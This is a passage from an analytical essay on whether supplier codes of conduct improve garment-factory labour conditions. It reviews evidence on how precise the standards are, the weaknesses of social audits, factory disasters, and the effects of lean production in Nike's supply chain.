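| Standard | How exact is the rule? | Can an inspector see a violation? | What does compliance cost the factory? | ETI sites with some improvement, out of 25 |
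|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health and safety | Often very exact | Usually | Often little | 20 |
| Working hours | Exact | Through records | Output at busy times | 16 |
| Legal minimum wage | Exact | Through records | Higher wages for some | 9 |
| Living wage | Loose | Through records, if someone sets a figure | Higher wages for many | Almost none |
| Equal treatment | Loose | Rarely | Freedom in hiring and promotion | 5 |
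| Union rights | Fairly loose | Rarely | Some control over the workforce | 5, with no growth in membership |

The union result is weaker than it looks from the number alone, since no site gained union members or a collective agreement as a result of a code. At two Vietnamese sites, union representatives said the codes had made them more active. On the Costa Rican banana farms, managers now told new workers that they were free to join a union, although some workers still thought they could lose their jobs for it.

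These counts have several weaknesses. A site that already complied had nothing to improve, and all six South African sites said they already met the law on overtime. Several suppliers declined to take part, so the sample probably leans towards the better ones. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm object to studies that rely on people's memories of past conditions, especially in industries with high staff turnover.

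The three Costa Rican farms don't fit this pattern. The standard "No harsh or inhumane treatment" is very loose, yet verbal abuse, once common at all three, had become rare. Workers told researchers that supervisors used to treat them like children. The ETI company owned these farms, and they were the only sites where workers fully knew what was in the code and had a working way to report problems. A vague rule seems to have been enough when the buyer controlled the managers and workers could complain.

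The Fair Wear audits offer a second comparison. The foundation's rule on hours is exact: a normal week of no more than 48 hours, at most 12 hours of overtime, and one day off in seven. Its rule on discrimination is a principle of equal opportunity. On a scale from 0 (full compliance) to 3 (worst), the average score for working hours was 2.19 at both the first and second audits. The average for discrimination fell from 0.81 to 0.42, narrowly missing the usual threshold for statistical significance. Egels-Zandén and Lindholm found that 30% of the 43 factories improved on discrimination and 9% got worse, while 19% improved on hours and 12% got worse.

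This is the opposite of what one would expect if exact wording improved compliance. But the discrimination figures are less reliable than the others, because even these auditors rarely detect discrimination. They recorded discrimination against women at only 12% of the 229 factories.

The two studies also seem to disagree about working hours, which fell at 16 of the 25 ETI sites. Much of the difference may come from how the researchers measured change. The ETI researchers recorded any reduction that people described. On the Fair Wear scale, a factory that cut its week from 85 hours to 72 would still get the worst mark, because its week would still be over 70 hours.

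Fair Wear's two reliable improvements, on child labour and employment contracts, each appeared on only one of three measures. The average number of remarks about child labour fell from 0.93 per factory to 0.56, and the severity score improved for contracts. Eight areas and three measures made 24 tests, and about one of them would look significant by chance. The study is good evidence of a small overall improvement but doesn't establish much about which kinds of rule work.

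### Exact rules are usually the easier ones

The difference between outcome standards and process rights is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of wording. A rule about fire extinguishers is exact, and it is also easy to inspect, cheap to follow, and no threat to managers' authority. A rule about unions is looser, but it also concerns something that happens mostly out of sight, and obeying it gives workers power over pay and hours. In Vietnam the law did not allow independent unions, so no wording in a buyer's code could have given workers a free choice.

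The ETI researchers found that audits by buyers or outside firms drove change mainly in "visible" areas that were easy to document, such as health and safety. *Decoding supplier codes of conduct with content and text as data approaches* (Vandenbroucke, Kantorowicz and Erkens, 2024) analysed 880 codes and found that over 80% mention discrimination and union rights, so missing text does not explain the limited change in less visible areas. The share mentioning union rights is higher than Ngo's figure, which covers a much larger group of companies.

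A better test would compare standards that differ only in how exact they are. The ETI study contains a few rough pairs of this kind.

Codes led to payment of the legal minimum wage for at least some workers at nine sites, but did almost nothing to bring pay up to a living wage, meaning enough to live on. Precision may explain part of the difference, because the law sets a figure for the minimum wage and the Base Code gives none for a living wage. But a living wage also costs employers more, and a figure doesn't raise wages unless someone makes employers pay it. In Costa Rica, unions had calculated a living wage, and some workers still reported earning less.

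Limits on working hours are exact and hours are easy to count, but managers who understood the limits still broke them because reducing hours is expensive when an order is late. Managers told the ETI researchers that tight deadlines made this part of the code hard to follow. Two of the six Indian factories had increased their hours as the time between order and delivery shrank.

The workers' committees in India are the most revealing case because they turned a process right into an item that an auditor can tick off. All six factories had a committee, and four had set theirs up because of buyers' codes. Workers in only one factory said the committee had improved communication with management. None of the six had a union, and temporary and contract workers said people feared losing their jobs if they joined one. On the Costa Rican farms, similar committees were seen as weakening the unions'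 ability to organise. These are small numbers, but they suggest that factories can meet a more precise requirement without strengthening the right it was meant to protect.

Exact rules also encourage suppliers to comply with the least effort. Many codes restrict the work that 16- and 17-year-olds may do, and two of the six Vietnamese sites and all three Costa Rican farms responded by no longer hiring anyone that age. Many workers and managers thought this was a bad result, because families needed the income and the young people had nothing else to do. Contract workers in India said that the medical boxes were emptied when no buyer or auditor was around. At two Vietnamese sites, protective glasses and drinking cups were available only during visits.

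Clear rules can still help suppliers. Five of the six Vietnamese suppliers said that codes had made them more aware of the law or more compliant with it, and some wanted buyers to tell them when the law changed. Suppliers found independent audits useful when these came with feedback and advice, but they dismissed self-assessment forms, which sometimes came with little guidance. Making the text clearer also takes little effort. But ignorance of the rules doesn't explain most of the violations that persist, such as long hours before a shipping date.

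### Do better-worded codes go with better results?

Another approach is to compare companies whose codes differ. *Do companies walk the talk?* examined what 810 codes that apply only to suppliers said about how the company would put its standards into effect. It looked for five things: openness about the supply chain, risk assessment and monitoring, training, correction of violations, and ways to report problems. Only 46 of the codes mentioned all five. The researchers also graded how far each code committed the buyer to act, and 83% did not commit the buyer to anything.

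They then compared the codes with ratings from KnowTheChain, a non-profit that scores large companies out of 100 on their efforts against forced labour. The 77 rated companies with a code averaged 34, and the 17 without one averaged 32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Companies whose codes made stronger commitments tended to have slightly higher ratings, but none of these links was statistically significant either.

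The result is inconclusive. With 77 companies, a correlation must reach about 0.22 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a modest link. But KnowTheChain bases its ratings partly on what companies publish about themselves, which should have made a link with their published codes easier to find. The ratings measure what head offices do and say they do, so they provide little information about conditions in factories. The study also graded how much a buyer promised, not how precisely it described its standards.

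In *Do companies walk the talk?*, companies whose codes referred more often to hotlines and complaint procedures had significantly higher ratings. More references to correcting violations or ending contracts went with slightly lower ratings, though not reliably. The paper therefore recommends that companies favour hotlines and training over audits and threats. Correlations among 77 companies are weak support for that recommendation, particularly since the paper calls its findings preliminary.

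*Symbolic or substantive?* (2026), a newer study, reports a clearer pattern. It used machine learning to sort codes by topic into three types, which it labels customary, cooperative and compliance. Cooperative codes were associated with the best environmental and social ratings, and compliance codes with the best social and governance ratings. But companies choose their own wording, and a company that writes a cooperative code may well treat its suppliers differently in other ways, which could explain the ratings.

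To measure the effect of precision, a buyer would have to vary only the wording of its standards. It could give a short principle to a random half of its factories and a detailed guide to the rest, then use the same auditors and the same consequences for failing in both groups. The studies of Nike, Gap, ETI and Fair Wear suppliers did not do this. The literature is large, so such a test may exist, but none has turned up.

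In 2015 Gap moved from two levels of severity to four in its factory scoring, but its treatment of failing factories stayed the same. Amengual and Distelhorst detected no effect of a failing grade on a factory's next audit under either scale, although the estimate for the second is imprecise because it covers little more than a year. This evidence bears only indirectly on the wording of standards, because Gap changed its scoring and not the rules themselves. In mid-2016 Gap kept the new scale and added the threat of lost orders, and factories that narrowly failed then improved. At least for those factories, unclear standards seem unlikely to have been the main obstacle to improvement.

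## Can an audit tell whether a standard is being kept?

Much of the evidence on whether codes work, including Nike's scores and Gap's grades, comes from audits. An auditor spends a day or two in a factory and has to judge what happens there for the rest of the year. This is manageable for the position of a fire extinguisher but much harder for overtime pay, because the auditor mostly sees what managers choose to show. Kuruvilla and colleagues found that good audit scores were not associated with fewer pay and hours violations in China, which makes sense if auditors regularly missed those violations.

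### What a factory can hide

Some of the best descriptions of audit cheating come from people in the business. *Governing Global Supply Chain Sustainability through the Ethical Audit Regime* (LeBaron, Lister and Dauvergne, 2017) draws on a survey of 31 suppliers at a Chinese trade fair in 2012 and 38 interviews with auditors and the consumer goods companies that hire them. The suppliers were chosen because they advertised brand customers and audited certificates, so the study can't show how common cheating is. But only two interviewees spoke well of audits' effect on standards, and auditors have no obvious reason to criticize their own trade.

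Managers know at least roughly when most audits will happen, and they use the warning. *Silenced*, a report for the British campaign group Labour Behind the Label, cites an auditor who said that factories very often send their temporary workers home before a visit (Bryher and Kettell, 2026). Giving the factory only a range of possible dates doesn't help much, because managers stall the auditors in the opening meeting while the temporary workers leave by the back door.

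Auditors also can't always trust a factory's records. LeBaron and colleagues describe suppliers that keep double sets of books. Workers in Pakistan told Bryher and Kettell about a simpler method, in which they clocked out at the end of the shift and then went back to work. This leaves an authentic electronic record that understates their hours, which is harder to catch than a forged one.

Interviews with workers could expose this, but they are short. One auditor estimated that a visit of two auditor-days includes two or three hours with workers, usually in the factory during working hours. The answers often sound rehearsed. Another auditor heard small children in a factory's day-care centre calling out that the buyer had arrived. Duncan (2025), in *Thailand*, quotes a Burmese migrant who said her factory had chosen the interviewees beforehand and exchanged rehearsed questions and answers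 with the auditing company.

Audits miss some of the work because buyers decide how far down the supply chain to inspect, and many stop at the suppliers they pay directly. LeBaron and colleagues heard that these suppliers responded to more audits by passing work to unauthorised subcontractors and secret "shadow factories". A company manager told them that many brands were surprised to learn, after the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, that their clothes had been made there.

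An auditor who suspects any of this can do little about it, and can't even insist that a manager open a locked drawer.

More audits don't necessarily help. A manager at Diamond Fabrics in Lahore told an OECD forum in February 2026 that auditors had been in the factory on 220 of the previous 365 days. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Figleaf for Fashion*, the Hansae factory in Vietnam went through more than 25 audits in 2015. They failed to detect and address wage theft, the firing of pregnant workers, excessive heat and other abuses that the Worker Rights Consortium, a labour monitoring group, found a year later. Deception can't be the whole explanation, because a factory can conceal wage theft with false payslips, but an auditor on a hot factory floor should notice the heat.

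### How a finding drops out of the report

Auditors often suspect more than they write down. Bryher and Kettell interviewed staff at three auditing firms active in Pakistan, all of which asked to remain anonymous. The interviews show how a worker's complaint can fail to reach the buyer.

Suppose a worker tells the auditor that a supervisor forged her signature on an overtime form. The auditor has to find a document that confirms it, but the factory's documents contradict her. In an audit for a certification scheme, the auditor must record either a violation or no violation, and cannot record a suspicion. An auditor might settle a dispute about pay by asking to see a bank transfer on the worker's phone, but factories have complained that such checks invade workers' privacy, and some have reported auditors to the police.

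The remaining findings then go to a closing meeting, where managers contest them, sometimes for hours. The buyer's compliance staff also want strong proof, since they have to persuade their commercial colleagues and then confront the supplier. One auditor said the firm usually doesn't raise a suspected violation without such proof.

This filter affects some standards far more than others. A missing contract is easy to prove, but threats and harassment rarely leave written evidence. An auditor can confirm that a factory has a harassment policy without learning whether supervisors harass anyone. After allegations of sexual abuse at a Jordanian factory, BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on responsible business, called even a robust audit system "insufficient" for such cases.

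Workers also learn from what happens after they speak. One auditor explained that brands don't punish large factories they rely on, even when auditors find big problems, while the workers who talked face retaliation and eventually stop talking. Workers at Combined Fabrics in Lahore said that about 50 people in one section asked together for a larger bonus in January 2026, and that the factory dismissed the whole section the next day. Workers who saw that would hesitate to confide in an auditor who will soon be gone.

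Three anonymous firms are a small sample, and they have an interest in blaming their clients' rules for what their own staff miss. But they also described serious defects in a product they sell, and the workers' accounts agree with theirs.

### One pay packet, three answers

Bryher and Kettell report a survey of 255 workers at eight Pakistani factories that supply international brands. Local advocates interviewed the workers away from the factories between January and June 2025. Of those surveyed, 80% had no copy of a contract and 65% received no payslip. Two-thirds worked overtime, and 75% of those said they could not refuse it.

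The pay results show that an audit's findings depend heavily on what the auditor compares. One worker, a cutter the report calls Bushra, took home 38,000 rupees a month and worked six hours of overtime a week.

| What the auditor compares her pay with | Legal pay per month (rupees) | Bushra's shortfall | Surveyed workers paid too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum for unskilled work | 37,000 | None | 6% |
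| Minimum for her skill level | 39,088 | 1,088 | 44% |
| Minimum for her skill level, plus overtime at the double rate | 48,860 | 10,860 | 65% |

An auditor who knew only the unskilled minimum would pass Bushra's pay. The jump from 6% to 44% comes entirely from using the right minimum for each job, and clearer text could help with that. The Fair Labor Association's *Challenges in minimum wage compliance and wage deductions* (2025) lists uncertainty about how to classify workers by skill among the long-standing problems in Punjab and Sindh, where most of the industry is. The law has since become less clear in Punjab, which stopped setting separate minimums for skilled workers in July 2025. A buyer could remove the doubt by stating in its code that a cutter is a skilled worker and must earn at least a set amount.

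The further rise to 65% comes from overtime that factories underpaid or didn't pay at all. The law already sets an exact overtime rate, double the normal one. To find the violation, an auditor needs to know how many hours people really worked, and a clearer rule doesn't provide that.

Labour Behind the Label took the findings to the brands, whose checks produced conflicting results. Next reported that a joint investigation had found one factory, US Apparel, compliant with the law, although it still had concerns about long overtime and inconsistent attendance and payroll records. H&M said it had found gaps in pay at the same factory and that workers had received three months of back pay. Managers at Tauseef Enterprises disputed all the findings, but a survey of workers commissioned by Carrefour strongly supported them. Levi's compared the findings on Combined Fabrics with the latest inspection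 by Better Work, the ILO programme. The inspection did not support them, and Levi's reported no further action.

The survey also has weaknesses. Labour Behind the Label campaigns on these issues, and the staff of legal aid centres chose the factories partly because they were nearby and their workers were easy to reach. About 30 people per factory described their own pay and hours, often without a payslip to check. So the percentages are not reliable estimates for Pakistan's whole industry. But workers did not report bad conditions everywhere. At Interloop, a factory in Faisalabad, only 7% reported earning less than the minimum for their skill level, and overtime was optional and paid at the double rate. A separate study based on interviews with 126 workers at eight factories supplying European brands, summarised in texfash's *Invisible Stitches*, also found wage theft and forced overtime.

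### Who pays the auditor

An auditing firm hired by the factory it inspects may lose its next job if it writes a harsh report. One of the auditors in Pakistan said that under some shared schemes the factory chooses the auditor, and that no factory will choose one it expects to be unfavourable.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016), Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analyzed nearly 17,000 audits by one auditing company. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer. They also recorded fewer when one of them had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when the team was all male.

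Some of these results could reflect real differences in factory conditions. Better factories may be more willing to pay for an audit, and a factory may have improved since the same auditor's last visit. The results on experience, training and gender are harder to explain this way, because the company would have to be sending its more experienced, better-trained and mixed-gender teams to its worse factories. More likely, audit scores depend partly on who does the audit, so it is risky to compare factories inspected by different teams.

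Factories often pay for their own audits. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 analysis of a supplier to 70 global brands, in which the brand made the factory pay in nearly half the cases. Audits ranged in price from $645 to $3,700. LeBaron and colleagues give typical auditor fees of $500 to $1,500 a day, so $645 would have paid for about one day of one auditor's time.

Having the buyer pay for the audit would remove the most direct conflict of interest, but a buyer that needs its goods next month may also not want to hear bad news. Several auditors told LeBaron and colleagues that fear of losing business pushed them to understate problems. The same study found that brands, which often present auditors as independent, give them strict instructions on when, where and how to audit.

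### What the disasters reveal

An audit can fail to protect workers because the danger isn't on the auditor's checklist, because the auditor misses a danger that is on it, or because nobody fixes what the auditor finds. Partners for Dignity & Rights' *Checking Boxes, Cheating Workers* (2025) groups the sites of the collapse in Bangladesh and a factory fire in Pakistan together as places that auditing firms had signed off as safe. But the two audits failed in different ways and need different remedies.

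Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors had inspected two of its five clothing factories under the code of the Business Social Compliance Initiative, a scheme set up by European retailers. After the collapse, the scheme said that its audits did not cover the building's structure, so an honest auditor could have passed a factory in a building at risk of collapse.

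A more precise code could have helped at Rana Plaza by requiring a structural survey. But the buyer would also have needed to send an engineer, since someone trained to read payroll records can't tell whether a column will hold. The Bangladesh Accord, an agreement that brands and unions signed after the collapse, brought in engineers. Even then, a survey works only if someone acts on it. Cracks appeared in the building the day before it fell, and the bank and shops on the lower floors closed, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

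A fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi killed more than 250 people on 11 September 2012. About three weeks earlier, RINA, an Italian certification company, had given the factory an SA8000 certificate. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that the fire was arson, but many of the workers died because exits were locked and the windows had bars on them.

Social audits, including those for SA8000, check emergency exits, which are among the easiest items in a code to inspect. A manager can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again afterwards, so the auditors may have seen open exits. A manager can't do the same with iron bars on a window, so part of the danger was visible all year, yet the factory still got its certificate. A longer description of a safe exit would have made no difference to an auditor who missed the bars or chose to overlook them.

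LeBaron and colleagues also heard about the Tazreen Fashion factory in Bangladesh, where the auditing company UL noted safety concerns during a 2012 audit for Walmart but did not recommend closing the plant or withdrawing business. Two months later the factory burned down and more than 100 people died. The standard and the inspection had both worked, at least in part, but nobody with the power to stop production decided to do so.

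Secrecy makes this kind of failure worse. *Fatal Fashion*, a 2013 report on the Karachi and Tazreen fires, points out that a buyer whose auditor finds a dangerous factory can stop ordering there without telling the workers, the government or the factory's other customers. This protects the buyer but leaves the workers in danger. The owner may not bother to upgrade the building, because plenty of less demanding buyers remain.

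These cases show that a pass or a certificate is weak evidence of safety, even on the visible hazards that audits are supposed to catch best. They don't show how often audits fail, because journalists and courts investigate an audited factory that burns down, but nobody reports on one where an auditor got a door unlocked and a later fire killed no one.

### Beyond the factory floor in Jordan

Clothing factories in Jordan rely heavily on migrant workers, who live in dormitories run by their employer. In a 2026 University of Nottingham study, workers helped map where they live and work. Ndure (2026), in *Report reveals hidden cost of Jordan's garment industry*, describes it as a study of control that reaches far beyond the factory floor. Business and Human Rights Centre's *Jordan* reports that social audits fail to capture restrictive and unsafe conditions there.

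*How Jordan's clothing industry exploits migrant workers*, by study co-author Grueneisl, describes shifts of 12 to 14 hours at busy times, followed by a struggle for hot water or a free stove in a dormitory with eight people to a room. Jordan's sponsorship system ties each migrant's residency and work permit to one employer. A Bangladeshi worker who fled abuse at her factory lost her right to stay in Jordan and could not leave without paying a fine.

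A better code could partly close the gap on dormitories by adding them to the checklist, so that auditors can count beds and test the hot water. It would do much less about the workers' dependence on their employer, which comes from Jordanian law. According to Grueneisl, factories also deliberately mix nationalities to make it harder for workers to organise, and no auditor would find that written down.

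Inspection has had some success in Jordan. The ILO set up a Better Work programme there after an American labour group exposed forced labour in 2006, and Grueneisl credits the programme with improving how factories recruit workers from abroad. But the most recent intervention began with an outside investigation by Labour Behind the Label and a British newspaper, after two young Bangladeshi workers killed themselves in 2023. The findings helped prompt an inquiry by US customs, which in June 2026 barred shipments from two factories run by the manufacturer Needle Craft. The company has not publicly answered the allegations.

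### When a more exact rule produces a better forgery

If a factory is hiding violations, a more precise standard can make things worse, because managers learn from it exactly what an auditor will ask to see. For example, a buyer can tighten the loose rule "Overtime must be voluntary" by requiring a signed consent form. One group of Pakistani workers told Bryher and Kettell that they signed such forms willingly while the factory paid them double for overtime. When their pay fell again, they refused. After a manager threatened to send them away, they agreed to let their supervisor sign for them. An auditor who checked the forms would have found a complete set.

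Requests for more records about temporary workers can also lead to fabricated records. One auditor said that a factory that pays a labour contractor in cash has no payroll for those workers, so it makes one up when an audit scheme requires it.

Written instructions to auditors could help expose hidden violations. They could require unannounced visits and off-site interviews, and let auditors report suspicions they can't yet prove. Instructions to buyers matter too. A rule that the buyer must stop orders within a week of an auditor finding a blocked exit would be more useful than a longer definition of "blocked", but only if the buyer follows it when a shipment is due.

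### What auditors say in reply

Auditors tend to answer their critics by saying that people expect too much of an audit. A manager at a global auditing firm told LeBaron and colleagues that an audit is "a diagnostic tool; it doesn't fix things". The three firms in Pakistan also defended audits as a way for brands to learn where their risks are, but none considered audits sufficient. Wood (2025) reports on a study that similarly concludes that audits can lead to real improvement when companies combine them with better factory management and more power for workers.

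This is a fair defence against the complaint that audits don't raise wages, but a poor one against the complaint that they misreport wages. A brand that knows nothing about a factory may be cautious, but a clean report gives it a reason to stop looking. Several of the brands that Labour Behind the Label contacted set its findings aside because they conflicted with earlier audits or later checks.

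The auditing industry's own reforms focus on individual auditors. Its professional body, the Association of Professional Social Compliance Auditors, examines and registers them. Short, Toffel and Hugill's results suggest that training is worth paying for, but registration doesn't change who chooses the auditor or how long the visit lasts.

The firms that Bryher and Kettell interviewed recommended treating an audit as one step in a longer process, since they often find things on a second or third visit that they missed on the first. One firm wanted factories to hire permanent compliance staff instead of consultants who come once or twice a month to get them through the next audit. Another wanted more scrutiny of the people who receive the reports, including the buyers' commercial teams. The firms also supported working with local labour organisations that can talk to workers away from the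 factory.

Off-site interviews are probably the most useful of these ideas, but they are expensive. The Fair Wear Foundation's audits, which include them, take nearly five times as much staff time as the audit described in Pakistan, which took two auditor-days. Primark told Labour Behind the Label that it had expanded its team in Pakistan, increased the frequency of its audits and added off-site interviews. Labour Behind the Label offered several times to help brands hold such interviews with local worker organisations, and two brands accepted.

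## Does building a factory's own capacity improve compliance?

Nike's overtime limit leaves little room for interpretation. Under the scoring guide that Distelhorst and colleagues reprint, a factory gets a C if more than 10% of its employees work between 60 and 72 hours a week, and a D if more than 10% work more than 72 hours. Factories break the limit anyway, and anyone who attributes this to a lack of capacity has to explain why managers who understand the rule and want to follow it still break it.

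### How a late delivery becomes a 64-hour week

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 T-shirts in a 48-hour week and has four weeks to fill an order for 40,000. The fabric arrives a week late, so finishing in the remaining three weeks would take 64 hours a week. If the factory stops at 60 hours, it will be 2,500 shirts short. The manager can ask the buyer for more time, look for extra workers at short notice, send some of the sewing to another factory, or make everyone stay late. The last option is often the easiest, and it is just as easy whether the code limits work to "60 hours" or "reasonable hours".

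A better-organised factory has more ways to finish a delayed order without exceeding the limit on working hours. It might have seen that the fabric was late and used the empty week to get ahead on another order. It might also sew faster. If its workers made 25% more shirts an hour, the delayed order would take about 51 hours a week, well within the limit.

The traditional way of making clothes adds to the problem. Each worker sews one seam all day, and bundles of half-finished garments sit between workers so that nobody runs out of work. A garment that needs only a few minutes of labour can take several days to get through the factory, so the factory is slow to react when a buyer changes an order. Lean manufacturing reduces these bundles, links the stages of production, and has workers catch defects as they happen instead of at the end of the line. This reduces the number of weeks in which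 a manager has to choose between meeting a deadline and complying with the code, even though the changes don't appear to concern labour standards.

### Two T-shirt factories in Mexico

*Beyond Corporate Codes of Conduct* (Locke and Romis, 2006) compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike under the same code. The same Nike specialists audited both. Workers at both belonged to the same union confederation and had the same legal minimum wage. The research included more than 90 interviews in 2005 with owners, managers, workers, union leaders and Nike staff, among others.

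| | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on Nike's M-Audit | 87 | 86 |
| Nike's compliance grade | B | D |
| Overtime | Voluntary, within the limit | Compulsory, over the limit |
| Average weekly pay | $86 | $68 |
| T-shirts per worker per day | 150 | 80 |
| Labour cost per shirt | 11 cents | 18 cents |
| Workers | 487 | 1,100 |
| Share of production for Nike | 10% | 50% |

Plants A and B had nearly identical audit scores but very different problems. Plant A lost points for its documentation on discrimination and harassment. Plant B's records were perfect, but it lost points for excessive overtime and for supervisors who yelled at workers.

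When Plant A needed extra hours, its managers announced the overtime and workers applied for it, whereas at Plant B supervisors chose who would stay. Plant B's day-shift workers started at 7:30 am and often worked until 7 pm, sometimes until 10. Several said they worked more than 60 hours a week, and Nike's audits in 2003 and 2004 confirmed this. Plant B also ran an evening shift, so it wasn't simply short of people. Supervisors said they kept the most experienced workers late because those workers reached the production targets sooner. The overtime therefore seems to stem from a shortage of skill, which a code of conduct can't fix.

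Plant A had recently moved from production lines of ten people to lean "cells" of six, in which each person runs several machines and the team finishes a whole garment. The change was expensive. Every worker got 25 days of on-the-job training, and workers who had been fully productive under the old system dropped to about half that level at first. The factory guaranteed most of their productivity bonus in the meantime. Nike's production staff gave technical advice and told the factory informally that the orders would continue. Across Nike's supply chain, visits from these staff were associated with better audit scores.

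Output then rose from 120 shirts per worker per day to 150, and sewing defects fell by 40%. Average pay rose from $68 a week to $86. Because pay rose about as much as output, the labour cost of each shirt stayed roughly the same, and workers received most of the gain in productivity.

Locke and Romis conclude that lean production let Plant A schedule its work better and so avoid excessive overtime. They also think it changed how managers saw their workers. Managers who have spent weeks training someone don't want to lose that person to a neighboring factory. At Plant B, where each worker did one narrow task, the head of operations described the strategy as "lowering the price of labor and increasing the quantity produced".

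It is hard to say how much of the difference came from lean production, because the two factories also differed in size, ownership and location. Plant A was in an industrial park near Mexico City, where a mistreated worker could find another sewing job, while Plant B was the only clothing factory in a poor farming area. Plant B also made more complex shirts, so the gap in output per worker overstates how much better organised Plant A was. The before-and-after figures for Plant A cover output, defects and pay but not hours, so the claim about overtime depends on the comparison with Plant B.

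Locke and Romis answer the point about location with two more cases. In the Turkish city of Bursa, they found good conditions in one factory and bad conditions in another, though both had the same owner, similar production systems and the same pool of workers. A Los Angeles factory belonging to Plant B's owners treated its workers much as Plant B did, even though it had plenty of competitors nearby. These cases show that the local job market doesn't fully explain working conditions. But the Los Angeles factory fits poorly with an argument about capacity, because it suggests that the owners' attitude mattered, and an owner's attitude is closer to "will not" than to "cannot". The Bursa factories also fit poorly, since they treated workers differently despite their similar production systems. Locke and Romis accept that lean production does not automatically improve conditions and must be combined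 with suitable employment policies.

### Nike's lean programme in 11 countries

Two factories can show how lean production might reduce violations, but they are too few to show how often it does. Distelhorst and colleagues studied a much larger sample. Nike had hired a consultant from Toyota, whose production system is the model for lean manufacturing, and began introducing lean methods at its shoe suppliers in 2002. It then extended the programme to clothing suppliers, and in 2009 opened a training centre inside a working factory in Sri Lanka, where managers from supplier factories spent eight weeks. Back at their own factories, the managers converted one production line as a pilot, adding the elements of the system one at a time. Nike's staff certified a line as lean once it met eight requirements, including a way for workers to signal problems to the whole team and quality checks at each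 workstation.

The programme did not teach factories about labour standards, and Nike didn't hold lean factories to stricter labour rules than other suppliers. So if violations fell, the cause was probably the new way of working rather than a better understanding of the code.

The study followed 300 clothing factories that had repeated labour audits from 2009 to 2013, and 64 of them adopted lean manufacturing. By the end, the adopters had better labour grades, averaging 3.14 on the four-point scale against 2.63 for the rest. But Nike had invited large, long-standing suppliers whose leaders seemed committed to take part, so the adopters may have been better to begin with.

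The researchers therefore used a difference-in-differences design, as Li and colleagues did for published violations. In an invented example, the share of failing grades drops from 40% to 20% at factories that adopt lean and from 45% to 40% at factories that don't. The adopters improved by 20 points. Five of those points probably reflect changes that affected all the factories, such as rising wages or more lenient auditors, so the estimated effect of lean is the other 15. The adopters' lower starting rate doesn't affect the estimate, because the method uses only each group's change.

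This comparison works if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the programme. Nobody can observe that, but Distelhorst and colleagues checked the two years before adoption and found no significant difference in trend. Afterwards the adopters gradually pulled ahead, and the gap became statistically significant after 18 months. By two years it was more than half a grade.

On average, adopting lean cut the probability of a failing labour grade (a C or D) by 15 percentage points. This is a drop of more than a third, since around 41% of labour grades at factories without lean lines were failing. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 29 points, so the true effect could be tiny or about twice as large as reported. Factories that converted more of their lines improved more, as one would expect if lean was the cause.

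Nike audited the lean factories more often, but allowing for the number of audits made no difference to the results. Allowing for different trends across countries shrinks the average improvement from 0.29 of a grade to 0.21, which is borderline significant, although the effect of converting more lines remains clear. The study also depends on audits to measure compliance. A lean factory tracks its own production closely and may keep tidier time and wage records too, which would help its grade even if workers' hours hadn't changed.

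### Better planning, or workers worth keeping?

The obvious explanation for the result is that better planning makes it easier to comply, as in the T-shirt example. Distelhorst and colleagues call this the management systems mechanism. It should apply to more than overtime. A factory with good routines labels its chemicals and keeps stock away from its emergency exits, so safety should improve at least as much as pay.

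The study's other explanation is a change in labour relations. In a traditional factory, a worker who sews one seam is easy to replace, and the manager can get more output by paying by the piece. Under lean production, workers inspect their own output, stop the line for major defects and suggest improvements. Managers can't easily measure that kind of effort, and they lose their investment in training whenever someone quits, so they have reason to pay properly and treat people better. In a survey of migrant workers in China that the study cites, 80% of those who planned to leave their jobs blamed low pay and 35% blamed poor working conditions.

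Nike graded labour separately from health, safety and the environment, which allowed a rough test of whether labour relations or management systems better explained the results. The labour grades improved, while the safety grades showed no clear change. In 442 detailed audits, the items that best predicted the labour grade were accurate payment of wages, a day off each week, legal benefits, proper time records and legal working hours. The researchers conclude that this pattern fits labour relations better, because it is hard to see how better production planning would by itself make a factory pay wages correctly.

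This argument is reasonable but not very strong. The estimated drop in failing safety grades was 10 percentage points, not far from the 15 for labour, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant on one measure of lean adoption but not on the other. Some safety violations, such as a missing fire exit, also take building work to fix, so neither better planning nor happier workers would fix them quickly. Both explanations predict less overtime, according to a note in the study. The cleanest test would track individual violations before and after adoption, but the study had only 16 detailed audits of lean factories from before the change and 34 from after.

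The two explanations imply different reasons why factories had been breaking the code. If compliance improved because of better planning, the factories had lacked the means to comply. If it improved because of labour relations, at least some factories could have paid wages correctly all along and started to do so when it benefited them. In that case, the programme still counts as capacity building, but it worked by making managers more willing to comply.

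### No improvement in China

The estimated effect of adopting lean was about zero in China, which had nearly half of the factories in the study. Adopters in India, Malaysia and Thailand improved by more than half a grade. Sri Lankan adopters did not improve, but they had less room to, since 85% of the grades at factories there without lean were already an A or a B. High grades don't explain the lack of improvement in China, where the figure was 57%, compared with 48% in India.

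Distelhorst and colleagues suggest that Chinese factories may not have adopted lean production fully enough. Six of the 16 adopters in China had converted less than a third of their lines, whereas all of the Indian and Thai adopters had converted more than a third. A factory can also rearrange its machines and put up the signs without giving workers a say, but the researchers suggest that lean needs workers who can speak up, and that China's official union does little to represent them.

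Either could be true. But the countries with large gains contributed only 25 lean factories between them, and India contributed three, which is too few to support much of a ranking by country. It is safer to conclude that the average of 15 points hides a lot of variation, and that a buyer with mostly Chinese suppliers had little reason to expect that much.

### A randomised trial in Bangladesh

Nike chose which factories to invite, so selection bias can't be fully ruled out. In *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, Boudreau avoided this problem by assigning factories at random. The trial took place in 2017 and 2018 with the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of 29 clothing buyers, including Walmart, Target and Gap, that formed after the Rana Plaza collapse.

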